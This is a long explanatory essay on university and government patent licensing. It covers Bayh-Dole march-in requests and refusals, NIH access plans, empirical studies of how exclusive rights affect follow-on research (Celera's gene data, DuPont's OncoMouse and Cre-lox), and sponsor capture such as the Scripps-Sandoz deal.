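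Supply was the larger problem. In the first quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million doses to the European Union, which had expected at least 80 million. In March, as infections rose, India halted the Serum Institute's exports, and COVAX, the international programme that supplied poorer countries, lost its main source of doses for months.

The licence probably caused little of this shortage. The Serum Institute was preparing to make the vaccine before AstraZeneca signed, and as the world's largest vaccine manufacturer it would have been the obvious supplier under open licensing too. More licensees might have spread the risk, but each would have needed months of help to grow the vaccine reliably. The exclusive deal added a company that could run trials and deal with regulators in many countries at once. The low price came from the licence's terms, which Oxford could demand because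 it negotiated before giving up its rights.

### How a march-in request proceeds

A public funder that did not negotiate terms beforehand may still be able to use march-in rights under the Bayh-Dole Act. Only the agency that funded the invention has this power, and it may act on its own or at anyone's request.

The agency must first establish that its money contributed to the invention. This can take a long inquiry because, as GAO notes, some patents name the wrong grant or do not mention federal support. The agency then notifies the patent owner, who has 30 days to comment. If the agency goes ahead, it issues a formal notice, and the owner can dispute the facts with lawyers and witnesses.

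The head of the agency then decides whether one of the Act's four grounds applies: lack of practical use, an unmet health or safety need, an unmet federal requirement for public use, or a breach of the duty to manufacture in the United States. If the owner or licensee refuses an order to license another company, the agency can grant the licence itself.

The losing side has 60 days to appeal to the Court of Federal Claims. An order based on lack of practical use or on public use has no effect until the appeals end, but one based on health or safety can take effect in the meantime. Once an order takes effect, the new licensee has only permission to use the patent. If the product is a drug, the licensee still has to set up production and win regulatory approval.

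### The requests the government refused

Agencies have received about a dozen march-in requests since 1980 and refused them all, according to GAO. No official list exists. Most requests concerned the prices of drugs or other medical products, but the first, from CellPro in 1997, was about supply.

CellPro sold the only approved American device for separating stem cells from bone marrow. A court had found that it infringed Johns Hopkins's patents, to which another company, Baxter, held the rights. CellPro asked NIH to force a licence so that patients would not lose the device. NIH refused in August 1997 because Baxter was taking effective steps to bring the invention into use. It was selling a device in Europe and had applied for American approval. Hopkins and Baxter had also agreed to let CellPro's device stay on sale until regulators approved Baxter's. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, was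 wary of intervening in a market for the benefit of one company. CellPro went bankrupt the following year.

Abbott developed the HIV drug Norvir with the help of a federal grant, not under a university licence. In December 2003 it raised the drug's American price about fivefold. Doctors mostly used small doses of Norvir to strengthen other companies' HIV drugs, and Abbott did not apply the rise to its own combination pill, so the increase fell largely on patients who took its rivals' products. In January 2004 a campaign group petitioned NIH to use its march-in rights. NIH held a public meeting and refused that summer because the drug was on the market and in wide use. NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, called march-in an "extraordinary remedy" that was unsuitable for controlling prices. IPWatchdog's *It's Time for NIH to Uphold the Law, Once Again* quotes his statement with approval.

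Even a real shortage may not be enough for the government to intervene, as the Fabrazyme petition of 2010 shows. Contamination had shut the manufacturer's plant, and patients were getting reduced doses. NIH concluded that a licence would not help in time, because no other company could win approval for a copy before the manufacturer restored supply.

Petitioners asked the health and defence departments to march in on the cancer drug Xtandi several times between 2016 and 2021. AAMC's *NIH Declines to ‘March-In’ on Cancer Drug, NIST Releases New Bayh-Dole Regulations* reports that NIH refused again on 21 March 2023, in a letter from its acting head, Lawrence Tabak. The drug was widely available, and NIH did not think march-in would lower its price, given the length of the proceedings and the remaining patent life. The health department rejected an appeal in February 2024.

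That second reason grows stronger the longer an agency takes to decide. The three patents in the petitions expire between May 2026 and August 2027. The first request came about ten years before the earliest expiry, and the final refusal came little more than two years before it.

### Whether price alone can be grounds

The dispute over price is about how to interpret the Act's requirement that an invention's benefits be available "on reasonable terms". Supporters of march-in argue that a price is a term, and that a drug is not available to people who cannot afford it. Opponents answer that the phrase concerns whether a product has reached the market. Senators Bayh and Dole wrote in 2002 that their law was not meant to have the government set prices. Brian O'Shaughnessy, who chairs the Bayh-Dole Coalition, an advocacy group, told Higher Ed Dive that the Act expressly rejected price controls.

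The Act's wording fits the supporters' reading better than the agencies' record suggests, and what two senators wrote twenty-two years later is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1980. But the Act sets no standard for a reasonable price, and no court has interpreted the march-in provision. A middle position is to treat price as one factor among several. A rule proposed in January 2021 would have allowed this, since it barred march-in only when based exclusively on price, but the government dropped that restriction.

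In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, published draft guidance that let agencies consider whether a price was unreasonable, or whether a company was exploiting a health need with an "extreme and unjustified" price. The draft defined neither "unreasonable" nor "extreme and unjustified". Only two of its eight hypothetical examples discussed price, and they concerned water purification and masks in an emergency. The three examples about drugs did not discuss price.

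GAO counted 51,762 comments on the draft, 91% of them in favour. That share reflects the campaign more than opinion, because 42,587 of the comments were copies of one form letter. Of the 1,022 comments that followed no template, 64% were in favour. All 52 universities that commented were opposed. They argued that companies would avoid federally funded inventions if the government might later object to the price, and that start-ups, which depend on outside investors, would suffer most.

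Both the hopes and the fears about march-in seem exaggerated given how few drugs are involved, and Xtandi was an unusually good candidate for it. GAO describes a study of 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022, of which 68 had at least one patent that disclosed federal funding. Only 18, or 2% of the total, had no other kind of patent. For the other 50, a company licensed through march-in could still be sued over the privately funded patents.

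Universities can reply that investors do not know in advance which product will be among the 2%, and that the guidance would cover every industry. The closest historical test is ambiguous. From 1989 to 1995, NIH required companies that collaborated with its laboratories to accept a reasonable-pricing clause. The number of agreements rose sharply after NIH dropped the clause, which suggests it had deterred companies. But part of the rise came from a new, simpler type of agreement for sharing research materials.

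### The draft guidance and the Harvard letter

NIST revised the draft in 2024 but never finalised it. Its officials told GAO that agencies and outside groups had not reached enough consensus, and that NIST had to consider the new administration's priorities. As of December 2025 they had no timetable. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the Trump administration had not withdrawn the draft either, though the Bayh-Dole Coalition had asked it to.

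The administration turned to march-in for a different purpose when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard on 8 August 2025, announcing a review of all the university's federally funded patents and the start of a march-in process. According to Zhang, the letter accused Harvard of reporting inventions late, neglecting American industry and failing to put inventions to practical use. Lutnick has also said that taxpayers should receive half the profit from university patents, though the Act does not provide for this.

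The legal basis looked weak. Lisa Ouellette, a patent scholar at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that the administration had not given a legal theory. Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a group that supports march-in to lower drug prices, objected that the letter named no product that was overpriced or in short supply. The Commerce Department can march in only on inventions it funded, and most of Harvard's federal research money comes from NIH.

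The patents were one part of a wider conflict over Harvard's funding and campus policies. Settlement talks collapsed on 3 February 2026, according to Duke Law's *Defense Department Cuts Ties With Harvard University*. Two weeks later, GAO reported that no agency had ever completed a march-in.

### Access plans

Since 1 October 2025, NIH has required companies applying for certain commercial licences to its own inventions to submit a plan for getting the resulting drug, vaccine or device to patients. NIH writes the approved plan into the licence. The Biden administration issued the original policy in its last days, and the Trump administration replaced it with its own version in July 2025, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Research Funding* recounts.

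In its access plan, a company can promise, for instance, not to raise its price faster than inflation. NIH will not consider an application without a plan, but it can waive the requirement if planning would make the product commercially unfeasible, according to *Access Granted*, a 2026 article in a Syracuse University law journal. Some commenters on the draft policy worried that it did not explain how NIH would enforce the plans. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), one of the groups that petitioned over Xtandi, points out in *The New NIH Intramural Research Program Access Planning Policy* that the public cannot comment on a plan before NIH approves it and that NIH need not publish even the non-confidential version.

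The policy covers only patents that the government wholly owns, so it would not have applied to Xtandi, whose patents UCLA owned. UCLA adopted an access policy in 2020, about fifteen years after it licensed the drug, and at least five other universities have followed, according to UAEM's *NIH Access Planning Goes Into Effect*. UAEM, which helped write UCLA's policy, says that licensing directors report no resistance from industry. If so, this weakens the claim that access conditions drive companies away, although a plan that a company writes itself is a much milder condition than a price set by an agency.

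### A power that no agency has used

No agency has used its march-in power in forty-five years. This might mean that the power is worthless, or that licensees behave well because they fear it. Several people told GAO that march-in is valuable as leverage, and officials at NIH, NASA and the Defense Department had said much the same in 2009. The lack of march-ins does not show which explanation is right, because it is consistent with both.

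The more likely a company thinks march-in is, the more it will give up to avoid it. Suppose a licensee earns 100 a year from a drug. March-in would bring in competitors and cut that to 20, while a price reduction that satisfied the petitioners would cut it to 60. If the company puts the chance of march-in at one in ten, refusing costs it 0.1 × 80 = 8 on average and lowering the price costs 40, so it refuses. It would agree to that price reduction only if it thought march-in more likely than not, but at one in ten it would still accept a concession that cost it less than 8.

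The record roughly fits this. Hopkins and Baxter let their rival CellPro keep selling its device while its request was pending, but they gave up little because they had no approved product of their own. They might have done so anyway, since removing the only approved device would have looked bad in court. Xtandi's makers faced repeated petitions for years and did not lower the American price to foreign levels.

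A more credible threat would also need clear conditions, because a company can avoid march-in by behaving well only if it knows what would trigger it. Neither the Act nor the 2023 draft says what price is too high, and the Harvard letter made the threat more believable but no clearer. Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited*, a law firm's advice to its clients, suggests that the letter may have been meant to create public pressure. It recommends that universities check their manufacturing clauses and keep records of their efforts to commercialise inventions. The threat may therefore improve compliance with the Act's paperwork, but O'Shaughnessy expects it to make companies warier of licensing federally funded inventions.

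## What exclusive rights do to later research

Scientists, unlike patients, need access to an invention so they can build on it. A later team may search a company's gene data for the cause of a disease, or breed a patented mouse to test an idea its inventor never had. Whoever holds the exclusive rights can refuse, charge a fee or set conditions on this research. Economists long debated whether such control helps or harms later work, but could not measure its effect. Since the 2000s they have found ways to do so, and the effect depends a good deal on what later researchers need from the owner.

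### One owner or many

In 1977 the legal scholar Edmund Kitch compared a patent to a mining claim. A prospector who found signs of ore could stake out the land and dig there without rivals. Kitch thought a broad, early patent did the same for a new field of technology. Without it, he thought, several firms would race to patent the same improvement, and all but one would waste their money. A single owner could coordinate work on improvements and share what was learned. Economists call this the prospect theory of patents, which is unrelated to the psychological theory of the same name.

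Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg described the opposite danger in 1998. They feared that biomedical research was becoming an "anticommons", a resource that too many people may forbid others to use, as universities and companies patented gene fragments, cell lines and methods that scientists need in combination. If a project needs ten licences and each owner independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the project has only about a 35% chance of getting all ten.

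Kitch wrote about one right over a whole field, while Heller and Eisenberg wrote about many small rights over one project. An exclusive licence can fit either case, depending on how many other permissions a researcher needs. The economists Jerry Green and Suzanne Scotchmer showed in 1995 that an owner who can bargain freely will always license a worthwhile improvement, because a share of the profit is better than nothing, so a single right blocks research only when bargaining fails.

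Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, set out a simple model of when that happens. Suppose either of two firms could develop an improvement for 60. The improvement is worth 100 or 80, and only the firms know which. If both try, each has an even chance of winning the patent, so both expect to lose money. When nobody owns the underlying invention, each firm hesitates in case the other is already at work. In equilibrium, at least one firm goes ahead 96% of the time if the improvement is worth 100 and 75% of the time if it is worth 80.

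An owner of the underlying invention can end the duplication by licensing only one firm, but must set the fee without knowing what the improvement is worth. The firm will pay 20 at either possible value of the improvement, but 40 only if it is worth 100.

| Chance that the improvement is worth 100 | Owner's best fee | Chance of development with an owner | Chance of development without one |
|---|---|---|---|
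| 30% | 20 | 100% | 81% |
| 70% | 40 | 70% | 90% |

The owner does what Kitch hoped for in the 30% case, but sets the fee too high in the 70% case, so the less valuable improvement is never made. Above about 95%, the owner again does better than the free-for-all, because a high fee is then almost always right. Theory alone cannot show which case is common.

### Exclusive rights as a signpost

Economists usually trace follow-on invention through citations, because patent applicants have to cite relevant earlier patents. If an exclusive licence deters other firms from follow-on work, they should cite the licensed patent less after the licence is signed.

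Drivas and colleagues found the reverse. In their study of patents from university campuses and national laboratories, private firms without a licence cited a patent more after another company had licensed it exclusively. The researchers think these firms see that a company has put money behind the technology and infer that related work has commercial potential. They tested this explanation against earlier disclosures about the same inventions, and the results supported it.

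It is unclear how other firms learn of the deal. Universities don't have to publish their licences, and many keep the licensee's name confidential. Firms can still find out through press releases, trade contacts and the licensee's own patents. Another possible explanation for the citations is that interest in the field was already growing and attracted both the licensee and the citing firms. Drivas and colleagues try to address this by looking at licences that came as a surprise, which reduces the doubt but cannot remove it. A citation can also come from a firm that is working around the patent. That firm is doing real research, but some of it may only duplicate what a licence would have let it use.

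Kwon (2024), in *Transfer of university patents and its impact on follow-on invention*, reached a similar result for outright sales. He followed 913 patents that 107 American research universities transferred to firms between 2000 and 2013. Other firms produced more follow-on inventions after the transfer, including when the government had paid for the original research. He found no evidence that the buyers themselves produced more.

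That last result fits poorly with the argument that a company with sole rights will be the one to invest. It does not refute the argument, because a company can spend years on trials or manufacturing without filing another patent, and Kwon's measure would miss all of that. But it gives little support to Kitch's theory, in which the patent owner is expected to lead the development of the field.

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, studied human genes, where fear of an anticommons was strongest. They matched the gene sequences claimed in patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment in the same genes. Patented genes had attracted more interest even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes could hide any harm. The study instead compared genes in successful and unsuccessful applications, and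 separately used differences in leniency among patent examiners. Both methods suggested that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on follow-on work.

An average effect of zero does not rule out harm in particular cases, and Myriad's control of breast cancer testing may have been one. The result is still strong because the sample covers the genes that Heller and Eisenberg worried about and the study's design addresses the most obvious source of bias.

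### Celera's genes

An earlier study of human genes, Williams (2013), *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, had reached the opposite result. It examined genes that a private company, Celera, controlled by contract. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories posted new sequences online within a day. Celera started its own sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001 with an incomplete draft. Of the 27,882 genes in the data, 1,682 were at first available only from Celera. Celera's control of each gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, and the project had done this for all of them by 2003.

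Celera's terms were fairly mild. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it free for non-commercial research if they did not pass it on. Universities that wanted fuller access reportedly paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory, and drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Everyone knew the genes would be free within two years.

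By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 scientific papers linking them to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the public project sequenced genes of known medical value first. Williams found evidence of this in the number of papers about each gene before 2001. After adjusting for it, she estimated that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

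She then ran two further tests on Celera's genes alone. The first followed each gene over time, and the number of papers rose in the first year after the gene became public and stayed higher. The second used the order in which the public project resequenced the genes, 1,047 in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Nothing about the genes beforehand predicted which year they would fall in. New papers on the two groups soon appeared at similar rates. But several years later, scientists were still less likely to have linked the genes released in 2003 to a trait, as if the extra year of Celera's control had permanently set research on them back by a year. The gap is statistically significant in only some of the years.

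Williams calculates that if Celera's genes had done as well as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests by 2009. Those totals use the raw gap, without adjusting for selection. A loss of 20 to 30% would mean roughly 750 to 1,100 fewer papers.

Williams suggests that the timing of licences may explain why such a short and mild restriction mattered so much. Suppose a company could develop a test for 60 and sell it for 100. If it negotiates a licence before it spends anything, Celera has to leave it at least 60 or there will be no test. If it negotiates afterwards, the 60 is already spent, and Celera can demand half of the 100. The company would be left with 50, a loss of 10, so if it expects this it never starts. Celera's licences seem to have come mostly after the discovery. By one count that Williams cites, only 23% of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals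 come before it. Firms may also have feared Celera's patent applications, most of which later failed.

Williams takes the existence of Celera's data as given in her estimate. After Celera entered in 1998, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised an early draft, and many observers credited the competition. If the prospect of exclusive rights brought the whole genome forward, the gain could outweigh the loss on 6% of the genes. Williams doesn't try to measure this. She concludes only that paying Celera a lump sum and releasing the data might have worked better than letting it control access.

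### DuPont's mice

The best evidence on how exclusive licences affect university research comes from genetically engineered mice. Philip Leder's laboratory at Harvard engineered a cancer-prone mouse, the OncoMouse, and in 1988 Harvard won a patent covering all non-human mammals altered in this way. DuPont received the exclusive licence because it had given the laboratory unrestricted funding in return for first refusal on anything patentable. DuPont also owned the patent on Cre-lox, a method its own scientist had developed for switching a gene on or off in a single tissue.

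DuPont used both sets of rights to govern how academics worked. According to *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008), a scientist who had made such a mouse could share it with a colleague only if both signed DuPont's licence and a formal transfer contract and paid a fee. They also had to report to DuPont every year on their progress. DuPont claimed "reach-through" rights as well, a share in any commercial product that came out of research with the mouse. Remaking the mouse from scratch was slow and expensive, and it also infringed the patent.

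Scientists protested for years. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that supplies research mice, announced that he would distribute OncoMice without a licence. Some researchers accepted his offer, while others feared the consequences. NIH reached agreements with DuPont over Cre-lox in 1998 and OncoMice in 1999. Russo, in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*, reported at the time that hundreds of scientists would be able to use Cre-lox without worrying about legal trouble. Academics now needed only a simple licence, free of royalties and reach-through claims, and could order the mice from the Jackson Laboratory.

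The agreements changed the terms for some mice but not others, so Murray and colleagues could compare the two groups. Their 2008 draft covers 2,223 papers published between 1992 and 1998 that each introduced at least one new mouse. About a tenth of the mice were Cre-lox or OncoMice, and the rest came from other engineering methods or natural mutation. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations are a fair measure of its use.

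After the agreements, the Cre-lox and OncoMouse papers received 24% more citations a year than expected based on the comparison papers. The increase was 17% up to 2003 and 34.5% from 2004 to 2006, so it wasn't a brief rush of delayed projects. It was larger for Cre-lox (32%) than for OncoMice (21%), which is consistent with the Jackson Laboratory already distributing OncoMice before the agreements.

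Most of the extra research came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 28%, compared with 11% for earlier users. The new papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and used subject keywords that nobody had attached to the mouse before. A laboratory with an established line of work could accept DuPont's terms, but one with a speculative idea had no reason to pay for an experiment that might produce nothing.

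In Kitch's theory, the owner needs to know what the field might produce in order to coordinate it, but DuPont evidently did not know about the experiments that strangers went on to do. Murray and colleagues explain the result with a model of who should control research at each stage. A company can order a scientist to run the most profitable experiment, but has to pay her extra for giving up her own preferences. Suppose the extra pay is 5 and the experiment has a 0.5 chance of reaching the next stage. If the next stage is worth 100, the order is worth 50, which is more than the extra pay, so the company should take charge. If the product is so remote that the next stage is worth only 8, the order is worth 4, which is less than the extra pay, so it is better to let her choose. Restrictions on a tool used in early research therefore limit scientists' free choice at the stage where it is most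 valuable.

DuPont, NIH and the Jackson Laboratory chose which mice to release, and they may have chosen the ones whose popularity was about to grow anyway. Murray and colleagues answer that the negotiations were private and their timing surprised the thousands of scientists whose citations they count. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, who include several of the same economists, contrast these mice with "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene. Knock-out mice were also patented, but nobody enforced that patent against academics, so the trouble came from DuPont's terms rather than from the patent alone.

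*Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (American Economic Association, 2016), a summary of the final article, reports that weaker rights did not lead fewer people to make new Cre-lox mice or OncoMice. Academics made most of these mice and were never motivated by licence fees, and DuPont kept its rights over commercial users.

### Patents that courts and governments opened up

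Galasso and Schankerman looked beyond genes and mice to a wider range of technologies, using American court decisions that strike down patents. An early version of their study covered 1,357 decisions on 1,258 patents between 1983 and 2008, according to Written Description (2013), a blog on patent research. All came from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, where a computer randomly assigns three judges to each case. Some judges strike down patents more readily than others, so whether a patent survives depends partly on chance. Comparing patents that drew different judges therefore separates the effect of the patent right from the quality of the invention.

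Striking down a patent raised later citations to it by about 50% on average. Applicants still have to cite an invalid patent when it is relevant, so citations before and after the decision can be compared. The rise began only two years after the decision, which suggests it came from new research rather than publicity about the case. A patent in force therefore received about a third fewer citations than it would have without protection, which is close to the loss Williams found for Celera's genes.

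The effect varied widely, though. For most patents, Galasso and Schankerman could not distinguish it from zero. It was large in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments (a group that includes biotechnology), and absent in drugs, chemicals and mechanical inventions. They found the same pattern in product registrations for drugs and medical instruments. Companies have the best claim to need exclusivity in drugs, and on this evidence exclusivity also does least to block later invention there.

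Patents held back later research only when a large company owned them, and the additional citations after a patent was removed came from small firms. A small firm usually has no patents of its own to trade for a licence, and it can't easily afford a lawsuit. The effect was large in fields where products combine many components with scattered owners, as Heller and Eisenberg would predict. But the sample consists of patents valuable enough to litigate in an appeals court, and removing a right late in its life may have a different effect from never granting it. Some of the inventions might not have existed without the prospect of a patent.

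The US government opened up a much larger collection of patents in 1956. To settle an antitrust suit, the Bell System, which ran most American telephones, agreed to license all its existing patents royalty-free, including those from its research arm, Bell Labs. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that invention building on Bell's patents rose by 17% over the next five years, mainly through young and small companies. It did not rise in telephone equipment, where Bell was still the dominant buyer and maker, so a free licence was of little use to firms that still could not enter the market.

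### Finished inventions and research tools

Exclusive licences seem to have attracted other firms in the studies by Drivas and Kwon, while exclusive control drove researchers away from Celera's genes and DuPont's mice. Mowery, Thompson and Ziedonis found both effects among the University of California's licences, which helps explain the difference. Their study, drafted in 2014 and published in 2018, examines what happens to the scientific papers behind a patented invention when the university licenses the patent. Nearly all of the licences were exclusive, and an analysis of the exclusive ones alone gave similar results.

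Mowery and colleagues first matched patents to papers by looking for papers that at least three of a patent's inventors had written together within two years of the application. For example, they matched a patent on adhesives modelled on gecko feet to two papers by its four inventors on how geckos stick to walls. The method left them with 728 patents and about 1,700 papers. As a check, they ran it on 170 pairs that other economists had matched by hand, and it chose the same paper 95% of the time.

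They then paired each licensed paper with one of the same age and field, with a similar journal and citation record, whose invention was patented but not licensed. Suppose the licensed paper goes from 6 citations a year before the licence to 11 afterwards, and its partner goes from 6 to 9. They would attribute the difference of 2 to the licence. This removes the effect of anything that changes both papers' citations equally, but it can't rule out the possibility that companies license the inventions they rightly expect to become popular.

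In the 2014 draft, a licence made no difference to citations in the first year. In the second and third years, licensed papers received 2.4 and 2.1 more citations than the papers they were paired with, a gain of about 25%. The delay fits the signpost explanation, since word of an unpublished deal takes time to spread and scientists take time to change what they work on.

The study also looked at research tools separately. It counted an invention as a tool if the university had signed a material transfer agreement for it, which is a contract for sending a physical sample to another laboratory. A check of 50 such agreements at Berkeley found that 49 covered things like DNA, cell lines or animals that the recipients meant to use in research. For tools, licensing was associated with a fall of about 30% in citations. Licensed papers received 3.6 fewer citations than their partners in the first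 year and 3.2 fewer in the third. There was no clear difference in the second year, but looser ways of matching papers to patents gave a fall in all three years.

These percentages come from the draft. The published version, *University licensing and the flow of scientific knowledge* (Thompson, Ziedonis and Mowery, 2018), reports that the overall rise is not statistically significant. The rise for inventions without a transfer agreement is significant, and licensed research tools still have fewer citations. The published results therefore support the claim that licensing helps research in general less strongly than the draft did, but the contrast between tools and other inventions remains. Because the number of tools is small (261 papers had a transfer agreement), the 30% is best read as an indication of the effect's direction and rough size.

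The contrast makes sense given what a later scientist needs. A chemist who reads that a company has licensed a new compound can learn everything she needs from the paper and the patent. She may take the licence as a sign that the area is promising, but the licensee has no practical way to stop her from studying why the compound works or looking for a better one.

A biologist who needs a particular cell line depends on somebody sending it, and a licence gives the sender a reason not to. If the licensee hopes to sell the cell line to laboratories, free samples take away its customers. If it uses the cell line in its own research, samples help its rivals. One scientist involved in a start-up told Mowery and colleagues that the start-up would refuse to share material with another company that wanted it for the same purpose. The speed of the fall is consistent with this explanation, since delays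 in sending samples would hurt later research at once, perhaps even while the parties were still negotiating the licence.

Surveys of biomedical scientists support this account. The scientists rarely check whether an experiment would infringe a patent, and companies refuse their requests for materials about twice as often as other academics do. This may also be why Sampat and Williams found so little harm from gene patents. A gene is an input to research, but anyone could read the sequence, so scientists did not have to ask the patent's owner for anything, whereas Celera held the data and its customers had to ask for it.

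Whether someone can withhold an invention therefore matters more than whether it counts as a tool. The same question arises for AI models, since outside safety researchers may need access to a model to study it. Patenting and licensing a tool need not hinder its use, as Stanford's non-exclusive licences for splicing DNA show. Some economists argue that transfer agreements can even make sharing easier, because a standard contract settled when the patent issues removes the need to negotiate over each sample.

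The explanation is incomplete. Galasso and Schankerman found blocking in computers and electronics, where a rival can often build the component from the patent. The threat there is a lawsuit after the product sells, which university scientists seldom face. In *Paths to Downstream Innovation*, Freilich describes several legal doctrines that allow research that a patent would otherwise block. She argues that researchers depend on them because getting a licence is often impractical.

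### What citations miss

Most of these results rest on citations. Patent citations capture later work by inventors who filed patents of their own, most of them in companies, while journal citations capture work by scientists who published. A licence could attract companies while deterring academics, and Drivas and colleagues would then detect only the increase among companies. Neither kind of citation captures research that produces no paper or patent. Williams counted diagnostic tests partly for this reason, since a company that keeps its research secret still has to advertise what it sells.

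Self-citations do not show that knowledge has spread, and the 2014 draft on California's licences did not remove them. If inventors write more papers on a subject after a company licenses it and starts paying them to work on it, part of the 25% could come from inventors citing themselves.

Citation comparisons can also overstate a loss. Suppose ten scientists switch from a licensed mouse to an unlicensed one that works almost as well. The licensed mouse loses ten citations and the unlicensed one gains ten, so comparing them shows a gap of twenty even though total research is unchanged. Williams's Celera estimates may be somewhat overstated for the same reason, because a geneticist who avoided one gene could study another. For patients with a disease linked to the avoided gene, the switch is still a real loss.

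The opposite error is harder to correct. Mowery and colleagues could observe only completed transfers, because a refused request produces no agreement. They also missed tools that scientists exchanged without paperwork, which is how most academic sharing works. If a laboratory asked for a cell line, waited six months and took up another problem, their data would show only a missing citation, which could have many other causes.

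## Capture: how licensees influence what is studied and published

Citations can show that scientists avoided a licensed mouse, but not whether the licensee influenced the institution that licensed the mouse. A university that depends on a licensee's money may drop questions the licensee dislikes or withhold results that would hurt the licensee's sales. Critics of industry funding call this capture, a term that is easy to overuse because companies that pay for research always get something in return.

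### What counts as capture

Capture happens when a licensee or sponsor gains influence over what the licensor studies, publishes or allows, beyond the rights it paid for. Those rights concern the use of results and include exclusivity, an option on later inventions, and enough time before publication to file a patent. NIH's *Developing Sponsored Research Agreements* (1994), guidance for universities that take both federal and company money, treats a publication delay of 30 to 60 days as generally reasonable. It says it is inappropriate for an agreement to let a sponsor direct the institution's research mission.

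Capture can occur even under a signed contract. A sponsor whose contract lets it veto a paper has in a sense bought that right, but it does not need a veto to use the invention. Whether the company's control amounts to capture usually depends on what that control protects. Delaying a paper until the patent application is filed protects the invention, but delaying it until the company likes the conclusion protects the company's sales.

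A scientist who freely chooses applied work is not captured, even if the public loses some basic research. A chemist may turn to drug design because she finds it more useful, or because royalties pay well. It would be capture if she dropped a topic because her department feared losing the licensee's money. Her publication list would look the same in both cases, so a drift towards applied research is weak evidence of capture. Contracts are better evidence, as are disputes in which a company objected to something.

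Companies can influence which topics are studied, what is published and who has access to materials. Most university research is not directly exposed to this influence. American companies paid for about 5% of university research in 2008, according to the National Research Council's *Managing University Intellectual Property in the Public Interest* (2011). The risk is greatest where one company provides much of an institution's or department's funding.

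### When a company should choose the topics

A company's control over research topics is sometimes an advantage. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) presents a model in which a company can direct scientists but must pay them more than a university that lets them choose their topics. Murray and colleagues used this model to explain the DuPont mouse results.

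Suppose a product will be worth 100 if two stages succeed. Each stage succeeds with probability 0.5 if the scientist follows the practical path. Once she has looked at the problem, there is a 0.6 chance that she prefers that path. Otherwise she prefers one that interests her more but does nothing for the product. She will work for 5 if she can always choose, and being ordered onto the path she likes less is as bad for her as losing 20. A company will give that order 40% of the time, so it has to pay her 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.

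| Stage | Company control | Scientist's freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Late (success is worth 100) | 0.5 × 100 − 13 = 37 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 25 |
| Early (success is worth 37) | 0.5 × 37 − 13 = 5.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 37 − 5 = 6.1 |

Success at the early stage is worth 37, the value of a late-stage project under company control. Company control is better only if the chance of success times the value of the next stage is more than the cost of lost freedom, which is 20. This product is 50 at the late stage and 18.5 at the early stage, so company control is better only at the late stage. A project is always worth less the further it is from the market, so the best arrangement can change only once, from freedom to control.

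In the model, an exclusive licence granted too early can also stop worthwhile research. A discovery might open up a second, more basic line of research, where success at the next stage would be worth 20. This line loses 3 under company control (0.5 × 20 − 13) but gains 1 with a free scientist (0.3 × 20 − 5). A company that holds the rights will therefore drop it, and if the licence keeps others out, nobody will take it up.

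Good evidence supports the assumption that scientists will accept less money for more freedom. Aghion and his co-authors cite Scott Stern's 2004 study of new biology PhDs who had several job offers. Stern compared offers made to the same person, to account for differences in ability, and found that jobs that let scientists pursue their own research or publish paid substantially less.

The model is less useful for research that might lower a product's value. In the model, all value comes from the final sale, so a company would never order a study that might show its product to be dangerous or no better than a cheap rival. Such a study might be very valuable to the public, but a company has the least reason to pay for it at the late stage, when the model gives the company control.

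On the same figures, a sponsor might gain from influence it has not paid for. If a company could steer a scientist who had accepted pay of 5 believing she was free, the early stage would be worth 0.5 × 37 − 5 = 13.5 to the company, more than twice what either open arrangement yields. The gain would last only until scientists noticed and asked for 13. Aghion and colleagues suspect that universities can keep their promise of freedom because they are nonprofits, whose administrators gain little from directing scientists. An administrator whose budget depends on one company has more to gain from directing them.

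### Scripps and Sandoz

The Scripps Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, received about $70 million a year from NIH in the early 1990s. In December 1992 it agreed to a deal under which the Swiss drug company Sandoz would pay it $300 million over ten years, starting in 1997. Sandoz would get the first chance to take an exclusive licence on everything Scripps discovered, while supplying 30% of the combined funding from NIH and Sandoz.

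Other terms had little to do with licensing. Bernadine Healy, then NIH's director, told Congress in June 1993 that Scripps scientists would need Sandoz's permission to consult for outside organisations and that Sandoz could keep other scientists off the campus (Los Angeles Times, *Government Denounces Scripps-Sandoz Deal*, 1993). BioWorld reported from the same hearing that Sandoz could also move a project to its own laboratories and forbid the Scripps researchers to continue it. Sandoz could withdraw from the deal if it disliked Scripps's choice of chief executive. These terms meet the definition of capture because Sandoz did not need them to license Scripps's inventions.

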